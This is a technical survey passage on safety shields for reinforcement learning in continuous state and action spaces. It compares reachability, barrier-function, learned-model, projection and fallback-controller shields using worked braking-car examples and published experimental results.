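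Except in simple cases, a computer has to solve the equation for this value on a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, four variables give 100 million values, or about 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Six variables give a trillion values, or 4 terabytes. A seven-joint arm has at least 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would need 10²⁸ values. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2018 source for the view that the method is infeasible beyond four state variables. Faster computers help little because each additional variable multiplies the work by 100.

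The heavy computation comes from the number of state variables, not from the continuous actions. If the dynamics are linear in the action and each action variable has its own limits, the best action for either side lies at those limits, so the solver needs a grid over states but not over actions.

Where the computation is feasible, it gives the least conservative of these checks, because it can represent safe regions of any shape. The remaining conservatism comes from the grid spacing and the assumed bound on disturbances. The shield needs little computation at runtime because it looks up stored values. Krasowski and colleagues describe a design from 2014, extended in 2019, that leaves the learned policy alone inside the safe region and switches at the border to the controller that the same computation provides.

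### Checks learned from data

Reachable sets, barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability all require a model of the dynamics. If no model is available, one can be learned from data, but the shield's guarantee is then weaker.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. At each step, the shield simulates many possible futures in which the policy keeps control. If a large enough share of them stay safe for the next n steps, the policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over. The test measures the risk of letting the policy continue from the current state, but doesn't show which other actions would be safe.

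They also calculate how many simulations the shield needs. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within an error ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, it needs at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) simulated futures. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,060, though 265 would be enough with access to the true dynamics. Neither number depends on the number of action variables, which makes the method attractive for complex machines. However, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of simulations.

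The bound for the learned model requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of next states to be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. For an error ε of 0.1 and a horizon n of 20 steps, that is 0.0000125. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this assumption is strong and may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. The backup policy is also learned, so it is reliable only after its training has succeeded.

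They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with camera images as input and two real-valued motor commands as output. Their baseline used the same kind of world model with a penalty for violations but no shield. In the simplest task, the baseline committed about 25,000 violations over a million frames of training, while the three shielded versions committed between about 9,400 and 13,900. The shielded versions' average return was slightly lower, at 17.3 to 18.2 compared with the baseline's 19.2. In a harder task, shielding reduced violations from about 52,000 to 30,000, but return also fell, from 15.8 to between 9.2 and 10.6. The shield helped, but thousands of violations are unacceptable for a machine that can injure someone. Many violations are expected during training because the shield starts with an untrained world model.

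*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) constructs the safe set itself from data. It replaces the control invariant set with a probabilistic one. From each state in this set, some policy keeps the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method assumes a linear MDP, in which the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights.

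The algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the safety requirement and works backwards from the last of the N steps. At each step, it estimates from data the probability of staying inside the set for the remaining steps, then subtracts a margin for statistical error. It discards the states for which the result is below 1 − ε, and repeats the process until the set stops shrinking. A set found this way may look safer than it is, because the algorithm has searched for a set that fits its data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the set with independent data before the shield uses it.

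When the confidence bounds hold, every state in the certified set has at least one action that passes the check. This result requires a finite list of actions, but the states can be real-valued because the method divides the state space into a grid and allows for the resulting error. To handle continuous actions, which remain future work, the method would have to optimise over the whole action range instead of searching a list.

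The experiment used a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. This version had three actions and a grid of 6,000 states. For both learning algorithms, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, and all 30 were with it. Adding the shield raised the number of runs that ever reached the goal from 23 to 28 with one algorithm but lowered it from 23 to 20 with the other, perhaps because climbing the hill requires speeds close to the edge of the safe set.

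The guarantee still includes ε, even after perfect results in 30 short runs. If the shield certifies each step separately with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The actual probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish this.

| Check | What the designer must supply | Work before use | Work at each decision | Main weakness |
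|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | Model with bounded uncertainty | Compute a control invariant set | Predict a set of states and test linear inequalities | Simple shapes exclude some safe actions |
| Control barrier function | Model that is linear in the action | Find h | Evaluate a gradient and an inequality | A good h may be hard to find |
| Hamilton–Jacobi | Model with bounded disturbances | Solve an equation on a grid of states | Look up stored values | Cost is exponential in the number of state variables |
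| Simulation in a learned model | Data and labels for unsafe states | Train a world model and a backup policy | Simulate hundreds or thousands of futures | Model errors can let unsafe actions through |
| Probabilistic invariant set | Data, known features and an initial safe set | Estimate and certify the set | Look up permitted actions | Finite actions only, and risk adds up over time |

### Why satisfiable rules are not enough

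Checking one proposed action does not prove that the shield has a safe alternative. A rule φ is satisfiable if at least one state s has an action a with φ(s, a) = 1. Realizability is stronger because it requires such an action in every state.

Suppose the car must still be able to stop before the wall after the next half-second. This rule is satisfiable, because a car 14 m away at 10 m/s can obey it by braking at 2.5 m/s². It is not realizable over all states, because a car 5 m away at 10 m/s will hit the wall whatever it does.

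The rule becomes realizable if it has to hold only for states with v²/10 ≤ d. Half a second of full braking reduces the speed to v − 2.5 and leaves a distance of d − 0.5v + 0.625. The car then needs (v − 2.5)²/10 metres to stop, which expands to v²/10 − 0.5v + 0.625. This fits within the remaining distance exactly when v²/10 ≤ d. A car slower than 2.5 m/s stops within the half-second. This algebra covers infinitely many states and actions without a grid over either.

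Krasowski and colleagues prove a general result: if the check accepts an action only when every possible next state also has a verified action, then a system that starts in a state with a verified action will always have one. Any check based on a true control invariant set therefore guarantees realizability.

Adding another rule can break the guarantee that a safe action always exists, just as removing full braking from a list of actions can. If the designer also limits braking to 3 m/s² for passenger comfort, a car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s has no permitted action, because it must brake at the full 5 m/s² to stop in time.

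Real-valued rules can also conflict in ways that a discrete shield would fail to detect. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three statements about two signals: x + y ≤ 1.53, x < 1 and y < 1. A discrete method that treats each statement as an independent yes-or-no variable may set the first to true and the other two to false. No real numbers satisfy this combination, because x and y would each be at least 1 and their sum at least 2. Wu and colleagues remove such impossible combinations while constructing the shield, so every correction it chooses corresponds to actual numbers.

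### An offline proof for continuous shields

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to check a designer's complete set of rules before deployment. It defines a proper shield as one that can return an action satisfying all the rules for every observation and every state of the shield's memory. The memory allows rules about the past, such as "do not repeat an action you have just tried here".

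They write the rules in LTL modulo theories, an extension of temporal logic. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) explains that this logic replaces simple yes-or-no statements with statements from a mathematical theory, such as inequalities between real numbers. As with the hot-water tank, the realizability check is a game against the environment. Here the environment chooses the observation and the memory, and the shield must always have an action that satisfies the rules. If the check fails, the designer must change the rules or the system. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) deals with explaining such failures.

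This logic is undecidable in its full form, meaning no algorithm is guaranteed to finish with an answer for every set of rules. The cause is an operator that refers to a variable's value at the previous time step. Rules can chain these references back without limit, so the check may need unlimited memory.

Kim and colleagues avoid the operator by rewriting rules to refer to the next step instead of the previous one. For a robot on a line whose next position is x + a, they replace "the position equals the previous position plus the previous action" with "if x + a lies in region r, the next position will be in region r". This works if the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter for safety. They call the rules that can be rewritten this way the anticipation fragment, and show that realizability is decidable for them. In their example of a rule against revisiting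 places, the number of regions and the time window must also be finite. Decidability guarantees that the check will finish, but it could still take a long time.

A successful proof also does not show that the rules are correct. In a deliberately simple example from the paper, the robot must never move below zero, and the rule forbids steps below −1 when its position is below 1. This rule is easy to satisfy in every state, but it allows a step of −0.9 from position 0.5, which takes the robot to −0.4. The correct rule is x + a ≥ 0, where x is the position and a is the step.

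### The navigation experiment

In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a target among unknown obstacles. It received 23 distance readings from a laser scanner, spaced about 15° apart, along with its position, its orientation and the target's location. It chose a forward or backward speed and a turning speed. The collision rules forbade turning if any obstacle was too close, and limited each forward or backward movement to the free distance in that direction.

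These rules alone could leave the robot rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle, so Kim and colleagues added a rule that divides positions and actions into cells and forbids the robot from repeating a recent combination. This rule made realizability a problem, because when only a few action cells are safe, a long enough memory can rule out all of them.

To see whether ordinary testing would reveal this, they ran 500 episodes with each of several settings and counted those in which the shield found no permitted action. The coarsest action grid with the longest memory failed in 336 episodes. A much finer grid with the same memory of 100 steps never failed, yet the offline check proved that this setting was unrealizable too. Zero failures in 500 episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode, so testing alone could not have shown whether a permitted action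 always exists.

For the remaining experiments they used a setting that had passed the check. During training, the unshielded robot had reached its target in 98.1% of episodes and collided in 1.2%. Unshielded success rates were lower in the separate test of the shield, and those are the proper comparison for the shielded results. The table shows results for three of the five robots they tested, with 500 runs per entry. The last column adds an optimiser that picks the permitted action whose turning speed is closest to the proposed one.

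| Robot | No shield: success / collision | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | With optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
| Partly trained | 85% / 4% | 85% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Fully trained, no laser data | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

The shield eliminated the observed collisions for the trained robots. They also succeeded slightly more often, but the gains were about as large as the variation between repeated tests. The robot without laser data benefited much more, especially from the optimiser. The shield still received the laser readings, so it could steer this robot around obstacles that the policy could not detect.

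The 1% of collisions in the bottom row happened despite the proof. Kim and colleagues attribute them to obstacles that the scanner missed, and write that more laser beams would prevent them. Beams spaced 15° apart leave gaps of about 26 cm at a distance of 1 m. The proof covers every possible set of readings, but not obstacles that are missing from them. In a second experiment, four simulated agents had to cross an area without coming too close to each other, and the shield had complete information. It reduced collision rates from 35–49% to zero. The unshielded agents in that test had no training in avoiding each other, so their high collision rates are a weak baseline.

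### Whether this was the first continuous shield

Kim and colleagues claim that nobody had previously designed a shield specifically to guarantee safety when both states and actions are continuous, and they repeat the claim in the version published in 2025. Taken literally, it is wrong. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists 14 earlier methods for continuous states and actions, the oldest from 2014. For some of them, the guarantee holds only if disturbances are bounded. These methods use the reachable sets, barrier functions and related techniques described above, and many fit the ordinary definition of a shield. Kim and colleagues include none of them in their comparison of shielding techniques.

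The claim is also incorrect for realizability. Wu and colleagues had already guaranteed realizable corrections for real-valued signals in 2019, and tested their shield on applications such as engine control and drone fleets. Their shield depends only on the rules and treats the system as a black box, so it accounts for a machine's future motion only if the designer writes that motion into the rules.

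Kim and colleagues' combination of techniques does seem to be new. They let a designer write separate rules, including rules with memory, and prove before deployment that an action satisfying all of them exists for every observation. They then use an optimiser to choose among the permitted actions. Invariant-set methods prove less, because they cover only the states inside the set, but that is enough for a system that starts there. Kim and colleagues note that checking every state may be overly cautious, since a shielded robot can never reach some of them.

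### Finding the action in time

Even if a safe action exists, the shield has to find it before the next decision is due. When the policy's action breaks a rule, Kim and colleagues' shield gives an optimiser a fixed amount of time to find the closest permitted action. If the optimiser runs out of time, a solver returns any action that satisfies the rules. The proof guarantees that such an action exists, but it doesn't limit how long the search takes. Kim and colleagues list their method as not real-time and describe the computing time as an open problem.

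Wu and colleagues reduce this delay by first predicting a correction from the signal's recent values and testing whether it satisfies the rules. Their shield calls a slower solver only if the prediction fails. This makes the typical case faster, but the worst case still includes the solver. For the braking car, the shield doesn't need to search for a safe action, because the algebraic proof shows that full braking works in every state it covers.

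## Correcting an unsafe action by moving it to the nearest safe one

Full braking is a harsh correction for a policy that brakes only slightly too gently. Action projection stays as close to the proposal as the safety check allows. Given a proposed action a, the shield looks for the action â that solves

minimise distance(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

With one action variable and one safe interval, the nearest safe action is the nearer end of the interval, which is why a proposal of +1 m/s² becomes about −0.91 m/s². With several variables, the shield must also determine how to divide the correction among them.

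### The formula for one linear constraint

Suppose an action is safe if g · a ≤ b. Here g is a list of coefficients, one per action variable, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The boundary of the safe set is flat, and g points at a right angle to it. The shortest path from an unsafe proposal to the boundary runs straight against g, because any sideways movement adds distance without lowering g · a. The corrected action is therefore a* = a − λg for some number λ. It must lie on the boundary, so g · a − λ(g · g) = b, which gives

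λ = (g · a − b) / (g · g).

If the proposal is already safe, this fraction is zero or negative. The shield then sets λ to zero and leaves the action alone.

For example, two motors share a power budget, so a₁ + a₂ may be at most 1, and the policy proposes (1, 0.6). The proposal is 0.6 over the limit. Since g = (1, 1), g · g is 2 and λ is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The shield subtracts 0.3 from each motor and executes (0.7, 0.3).

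This answer gives changes to the two motors equal weight. If changes to a₁ count four times as much, the shield minimises 4 × (change in a₁)² + (change in a₂)². Each variable then moves in proportion to its entry in g divided by its weight, which is 1/4 for the first motor and 1 for the second. The two reductions must add up to 0.6, so they are 0.12 and 0.48, and the result is (0.88, 0.12). The two corrections are equally safe but may affect the task very differently.

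The units of each action variable affect which safe action counts as nearest. Expressing a steering angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies every change in it by about 57, and every squared change by about 3,300. The shield would then adjust almost any other variable before changing the steering. Designers can avoid this by dividing each variable by its permitted range before measuring distance.

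### Learning the constraint from data

An early shield for reinforcement learning used this formula with a constraint learned from data. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, considered machines with measurable safety signals, such as the temperature in a data centre, that must stay below a limit. They trained a small neural network to predict how the next value of each signal depends on the action:

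next value ≈ current value + g(s) · a.

The network's prediction can depend on the state s in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action. The limit on the signal is therefore a single linear constraint on the action, and the formula for λ gives the correction with a few multiplications. The training data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

Dalal and colleagues tested this safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target inside a bounded region, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. None of the ten training runs per task violated a constraint with the layer, while many episodes without it ended in a violation, even when the agent was penalized for coming close to the edge. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned a good policy.

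These results show that a simple learned model can be enough, but they don't guarantee safety. The formula finds the exact nearest action that satisfies the learned constraint, which may differ from the real one. The safety layer can also perform worse even when the network's predictions become more accurate, as happened when Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode.

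The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so it suits systems in which adjusting one or a few actions can prevent a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a safety critic, a trained function whose value indicates whether the system is likely to stay safe over a longer horizon. The method changes the policy's action as little as possible so that the critic's value indicates safety.

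### Several constraints at once

Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes that at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. This is reasonable for a ball that is usually close to only one wall, but other systems often reach several limits at once.

Correcting an action for one constraint at a time can fail. Suppose the two motors must also have non-negative power, and the policy proposes (1.5, 0.1). The formula for the shared budget gives (1.2, −0.2). Raising the negative value to zero gives (1.2, 0), which is over the budget again. The nearest action that satisfies both constraints is (1, 0), which the shield finds only by solving for both together.

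Minimising a squared distance under several linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably. If at least one action satisfies all the constraints, exactly one such action is nearest to the proposed one. Control barrier functions fit this form because their conditions are linear in the action. For the braking car with γ = 1, the program changes a proposed acceleration of −1 m/s² to −3 m/s².

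The actuator limits have to be part of the program. If the shield projected onto the barrier constraint alone and the hardware then clipped the result to what the motors can deliver, the executed action might violate the constraint. With the limits included, the program has no solution when they conflict with the constraint, so the conflict can be detected.

### Planning to a safe place

A barrier function has to summarise all future danger in one formula, whereas a predictive safety filter plans ahead. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a safe terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. Among these sequences, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. It executes only that first action, then plans again at the next step.

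For the car, the terminal set could be "standing still in front of the wall". From 10 m/s, full braking takes two seconds, or four half-second steps. With N = 3, the filter finds no plan, although the car could easily stop before the wall 14 m away. With N = 4, the only valid plan is to brake fully throughout, so the filter changes every proposal to −5 m/s². With N = 5, the horizon is long enough for the filter to find the true limit of about −0.91 m/s². A longer horizon makes the filter less restrictive but gives it more variables to optimise.

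*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) developed such a filter for systems whose dynamics are partly unknown. The designer supplies only a small terminal set, and the filter extends it through planning. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) explains that the filter implicitly defines an invariant set if a valid plan at one step ensures a valid plan at the next.

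Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down (0°) to standing upright (180°) without passing 185°. The terminal set contained low-speed states within 30° of the bottom, and each plan had 20 steps. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, without a violation, while the same learning method without the filter broke the limits. The filter intervened less as the learned model improved. The 5° margin demands precision, but the pendulum has only two state variables and one action variable.

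### Projection around obstacles

Quadratic programs require a convex safe set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Obstacles often make the safe set non-convex, as in the steering example, where it consists of two separate intervals.

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis*, project onto such sets directly. They first calculate where the system could go under all available actions and represent the result as a polynomial zonotope. In an ordinary zonotope, each generator is multiplied by a single factor. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of factors, so it can have curved sides and need not be convex. Some factors represent the action and others represent uncertainty, so the shield can determine which actions keep the system away from an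 obstacle for every possible value of the uncertain factors.

To avoid an obstacle with flat sides, the system must stay beyond at least one side, and the shield must choose which one. The optimisation problem represents this choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes it a mixed-integer program. In the steering example, the angle must be at most −10° or at least 10°. A proposed angle of 4° is 14° from the first range and 6° from the second, so the program chooses 10°.

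With ten constraints of four sides each, these choices give 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of constraints. To save time, Kochdumper and colleagues offer the options of merging similar constraints, calculating reachable sets in advance, or replacing the curved sets with ordinary zonotopes that enclose them, though each of these simplifications excludes some safe actions.

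They measured the average time needed to solve the projection problem in three tests.

| Test | State variables | Planning horizon | Average solving time | Time between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small real racecar | 5 | 2 s | 0.14 s | As soon as the solver finishes |
| Simulated traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 0.043 s | 0.4 s |
| Simulated drone in two dimensions | 6 | 0.5 s | 0.004 s | 0.02 s |

The drone had the most state variables but the shortest solving time, because its safe set was convex and the problem needed no binary variables. The shape of the safe set can therefore matter more than the size of the system. These values are all averages, but a shield that has to meet a deadline also needs a limit on how long its slowest calculation can take.

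On the racecar, the unshielded policy crashed into an obstacle, while the shielded one drove around it and reached the goal. The car's top speed was 0.5 m/s, so it moved at most 7 cm during an average calculation. According to Kochdumper and colleagues' 2022 preprint, the shield reduced collisions from 10 to zero in a traffic test of 2,000 scenarios, and raised the number in which the car reached its goal from 1,907 to 1,925. Merging similar constraints cut the solving time to 0.035 seconds, but the car reached its goal in one fewer scenario. The unshielded policy was already safe in 99.5% of scenarios, so this test mainly shows that the shield rarely interferes with a safe policy, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unsafe one.

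In a fourth test, a simulated drone flew through 100 tunnels filled with boxes, and a shield using projection changed the action in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps (88%). An earlier shield that looked for safe actions by random sampling intervened equally often. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with projection, about 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s with sampling. But the shield still intervened so often that the drone's path depended heavily on it.

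The basic method guarantees safety only until the end of its planning horizon. To extend the guarantee, Kochdumper and colleagues propose adding a separate fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop.

### Jumps between separate safe regions

If the safe set is not convex, projection can turn two almost identical proposals into very different actions. In the steering example, it changes −1° to −10° and +1° to +10°. A proposal of exactly 0° has two nearest safe actions, so the result depends on how the software breaks the tie.

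A little sensor noise can make a policy's output alternate between −1° and +1°. The shield would then command a swing of 20° at every step. Real wheels take time to turn, so they could spend much of each swing in the unsafe range between the two commands. Each command would still pass a safety check that assumes the wheels respond instantly.

This cannot happen with a convex safe set and straight-line distance, because projection then never moves two actions farther apart. One remedy is therefore to project onto a convex inner approximation, a convex set that lies entirely within the safe set. For example, if the shield keeps only the interval from 10° to 30°, both −1° and +1° become 10°. Kochdumper and colleagues mention using the largest convex part of the safe set, mainly to make the calculation faster.

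However, the shield now rejects some harmless actions. For example, it moves a proposal of −12° by 22° to the other side, although that proposal was safe and would have passed unchanged before. The right-hand route might also be a dead end. And if the shield selects the largest part anew at every step, it can still switch between the two parts when they are similar in size. It is safer to keep the previously selected part for as long as it contains a safe action.

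### Corrections that land on the boundary

Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set. When the braking car's policy is centred on coasting, about 82% of its proposals are unsafe, and the shield changes all of them to the same value, about −0.91 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues illustrate this effect as spikes of probability at the boundary, which also affect how a policy learns.

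An action on the boundary leaves no room for error. The limit in the example is about −0.907 m/s². If the software rounds this to −0.9, the car will be 8 mm short of the distance it needs to stop. If the brakes turn out to be 2% weaker than the model assumes, it will be 19 cm short.

The usual remedy is to add a margin. If the shield requires half a metre of spare distance, the limit moves from −0.91 to about −1.38 m/s². With this margin, the car can still stop if its brakes are up to about 5% weaker than expected. But it brakes harder and can never use the last half metre in front of the wall.

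Margins can exclude much of the safe region when there are many dimensions or the plan is long. In Dalal and colleagues' three-dimensional ball task, the region was a cube with sides of length 1, and the layer kept a distance of 0.1 from each face. This left a cube with sides of 0.8 and 51% of the original volume. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter uses margins that grow along the plan because prediction errors accumulate. With the settings from their pendulum test, the margin reaches about 38% of the 30° limit at the end of the 20 steps, so the last planned state must be within about 18.6° of the bottom.

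### Small corrections that lead to large ones

Projection makes the smallest change at the current step, even if this requires a much larger change later. Suppose the car's policy always proposes to coast. At the first step, the shield brakes at 0.91 m/s², which uses up all the spare stopping distance. At the next step, the only safe action is full braking. If the shield had braked at 2.5 m/s² at the first step, any braking rate from about 2.93 to 5 m/s² would have been safe at the second.

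If the model were perfect, the car would stay safe either way. But the ride would be rough, and the car would depend on its brakes performing exactly as expected. Steady braking at about 3.6 m/s² would also stop it at the wall. Over the whole stop, the squared corrections add up to about 36 for steady braking and 48 for repeated projection, so projecting one step at a time doesn't minimize the total correction.

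*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes this problem in predictive filters. The filter lets the system come very close to a limit and then corrects strongly. The policy steers back towards the limit as soon as it regains control, and the cycle repeats. This oscillation, called chattering, can cause discomfort, and it can also cause violations because the model may be inaccurate when the action changes so rapidly.

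Their remedy is to minimise the corrections over the next M steps together. The filter simulates what the policy would propose at each of these steps and searches for a safe plan that stays close to the whole sequence. On a small real drone, planning corrections over ten steps reduced the average size of the oscillations near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The change does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the constraints on the plan stay the same.

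This method runs the policy several times per decision on simulated states, which may be inaccurate. It also intervenes earlier, so it sometimes changes an action that would have been safe. A simpler approach penalises any rapid change in the action, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against it for general use because it alters quick movements even when the system is far from any limit.

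### When the solver finds nothing or finishes late

A projection problem may have no solution, either because the plan is too short or because an unexpected disturbance has pushed the system outside the region the shield was designed for. Predictive filters can then use the plan from the previous step, which already leads to the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter first looks for a new plan with the full N steps. If it finds none, it searches again with N − 1 steps. With a perfect model, this second search must succeed, because the rest of the old plan is a solution. The filter can keep shortening the plan until the system reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

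In the meantime, the policy has little or no influence on what the machine does. The old plan may also be out of date. If a pedestrian steps into the road after the shield made the plan, the rest of it is safe only if the shield allowed for this. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles can make the terminal set change over time, and they know of no straightforward way to preserve the guarantee in that case.

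Model errors are a further problem because they can take the machine off the path predicted by the old plan. Margins cover errors up to a chosen size. For larger ones, *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which the plan may violate for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and it guides the system back to states where the original filter works. The system may break its limits during this recovery.

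The solver may also miss its deadline. If it has already found an action that satisfies all the constraints, the shield can use that one, even if the correction is larger than necessary. Otherwise, the shield needs a backup action ready.

The machine also keeps moving during the calculation. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed amount of computing time, predicting every state the system could reach by the end of it, and planning from those states. If the solver misses the deadline, the shield continues with the previous safe solution or performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

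Reserving time for the calculation makes the shield stricter, so a slower solver can lead to a stronger correction. If the car coasts at 10 m/s during a 0.14-second calculation, it travels 1.4 m and has only 12.6 m left when the new action begins. The gentlest safe braking then rises from about 0.91 to 2.25 m/s².

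## Replacing an unsafe action with a fallback, and switching smoothly

A projection shield needs a backup action in case its solver finds no solution or runs out of time. Action replacement uses a backup for every unsafe action the agent proposes, so the shield never has to search for the closest safe action.

### Random safe actions and fallback controllers

One option is to draw a random action from the safe action set. With real-valued actions, this requires either describing the whole set or drawing actions until one passes the safety check.

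Random draws also make the motion erratic. For the car 14 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the safe accelerations run from −5 to about −0.91 m/s². Two uniform draws from this range differ by about 1.4 m/s² on average, so a shield that drew a new value every half-second would keep changing the braking for no reason.

The shield can instead replace an unsafe action with a fallback action from a trusted controller. This requires only one safe action per state, so the shape of the safe action set and the number of action variables don't matter. For example, a controller that brings a seven-joint arm to rest supplies all seven torques at once, so the shield doesn't have to search a seven-dimensional space.

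Some shields that appear to use a fallback controller choose replacement actions from a finite list. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes a shield that limits the safety cost of each action according to the remaining safety budget and the traffic. The definition allows the shield to choose among acceptable alternatives or use a predefined controller, but in the experiments it searches a list of driving commands for the one with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle. The shield reduced the average collision rate in four simulated driving tasks from 8.2% to 0.7%. If steering and acceleration could take any real value, the same search would be an optimisation problem that the shield had to solve before every deadline.

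Tomashevskiy also assumes that an acceptable fallback exists in every state the car encounters. A designer would normally have to prove this property, called realizability. The check considers only the cost of the current action, so an action can pass and still lead to a state where every command is too risky.

### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding checks at every step that the fallback will still work. In the original version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the designer supplies a backup policy and an invariant set of states from which this policy keeps the system safe indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, reaches the invariant set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state.

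When the learned policy proposes an action, the shield simulates it for one step. It then simulates the backup policy from the predicted state to check whether that state is recoverable. If it is, the shield executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action for the current state.

For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the invariant set contains the states where the car is stopped in front of the wall. If the learned policy proposes −1 m/s², the car will be 9.13 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s after half a second. Full braking would then need 9.03 m, so the shield accepts the proposal. A proposal of −0.5 m/s² would leave the car 9.06 m from the wall, but full braking would then need 9.51 m, so the shield brakes fully instead.

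*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the safety proof works by induction. The recoverable states act as a control invariant set, because the system stays in them whether the shield accepts the proposed action or uses the backup. The learned policy can be any neural network, because the proof relies only on the backup policy and the model.

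As with a predictive safety filter, the invariant set can be small. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) describes a backup that brakes the robot to an equilibrium point, then holds it there with a stabilising controller. The shield simulates N + 1 steps per decision without solving an optimisation problem. However, *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that all versions of the method need a representation of the safe states, so someone still has to define where the robot can recover to.

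The main disadvantage of model predictive shielding is that it either keeps the proposed action or replaces it entirely. Projection would change the proposal of −0.5 m/s² to about −0.91 m/s², while model predictive shielding changes it to −5 m/s². The backup policy also does not take the task into account. Dynamic model predictive shielding addresses this by replacing the backup action with one from a planner, which searches for the route back to safety that earns the most reward.

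A backup controller can also be combined with projection, as *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes. The method starts with a small backup set and expands it to include every state from which the backup controller can safely reach the original set within a fixed time. This larger set is invariant, and the shield makes the smallest correction that keeps the system inside it. Ordinary barrier conditions may have no solution when the actuators have limits, but here the backup controller's action always satisfies the condition within those limits.

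### Recovering with a learned model

If the model is wrong, the simulated recovery may not work in reality. Earlier versions of model predictive shielding assumed known, deterministic dynamics, relied on heuristics that weaken the guarantee, or drew many samples from a known random model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns the dynamics while the system operates, using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction.

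The shield predicts the effect of the proposed action followed by N steps of the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states, which is larger where the model has little training data. The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Because the backup controller is linear, the shield can calculate the ellipsoids with formulas instead of sampling.

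This greatly reduces the computation needed for strict tolerances. A shield that relied on sampling would need about 46,000 simulated recoveries per check to establish, with 99% confidence, that the chance of a failed recovery is at most 0.0001. (Goodall and Belardinelli give this number for a tolerance of 0.00001, but their formula yields about 460,000 for that tolerance.) The risk still adds up over time. At 0.0001 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 90%.

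The method still requires a backup controller and an invariant set in advance. The proof also assumes that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the predicted states roughly follow a normal distribution. Violations occurred early in training, when the model was not yet accurate enough.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and observed no violations at the end of training. Of the methods with perfect observed safety, theirs had the highest average return in seven tasks, including two ties. On a mountain-driving task, it scored 91.3, compared with 85.1 for the original model predictive shielding and 81.2 for the dynamic version, even though both of those had the advantage of exact dynamics and no noise. In a task that rewarded a balancing cart for moving at a target speed, their method scored only 30.7, while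 the dynamic version scored 65.1. An unshielded method scored 171 on the same task but was safe only 81% of the time.

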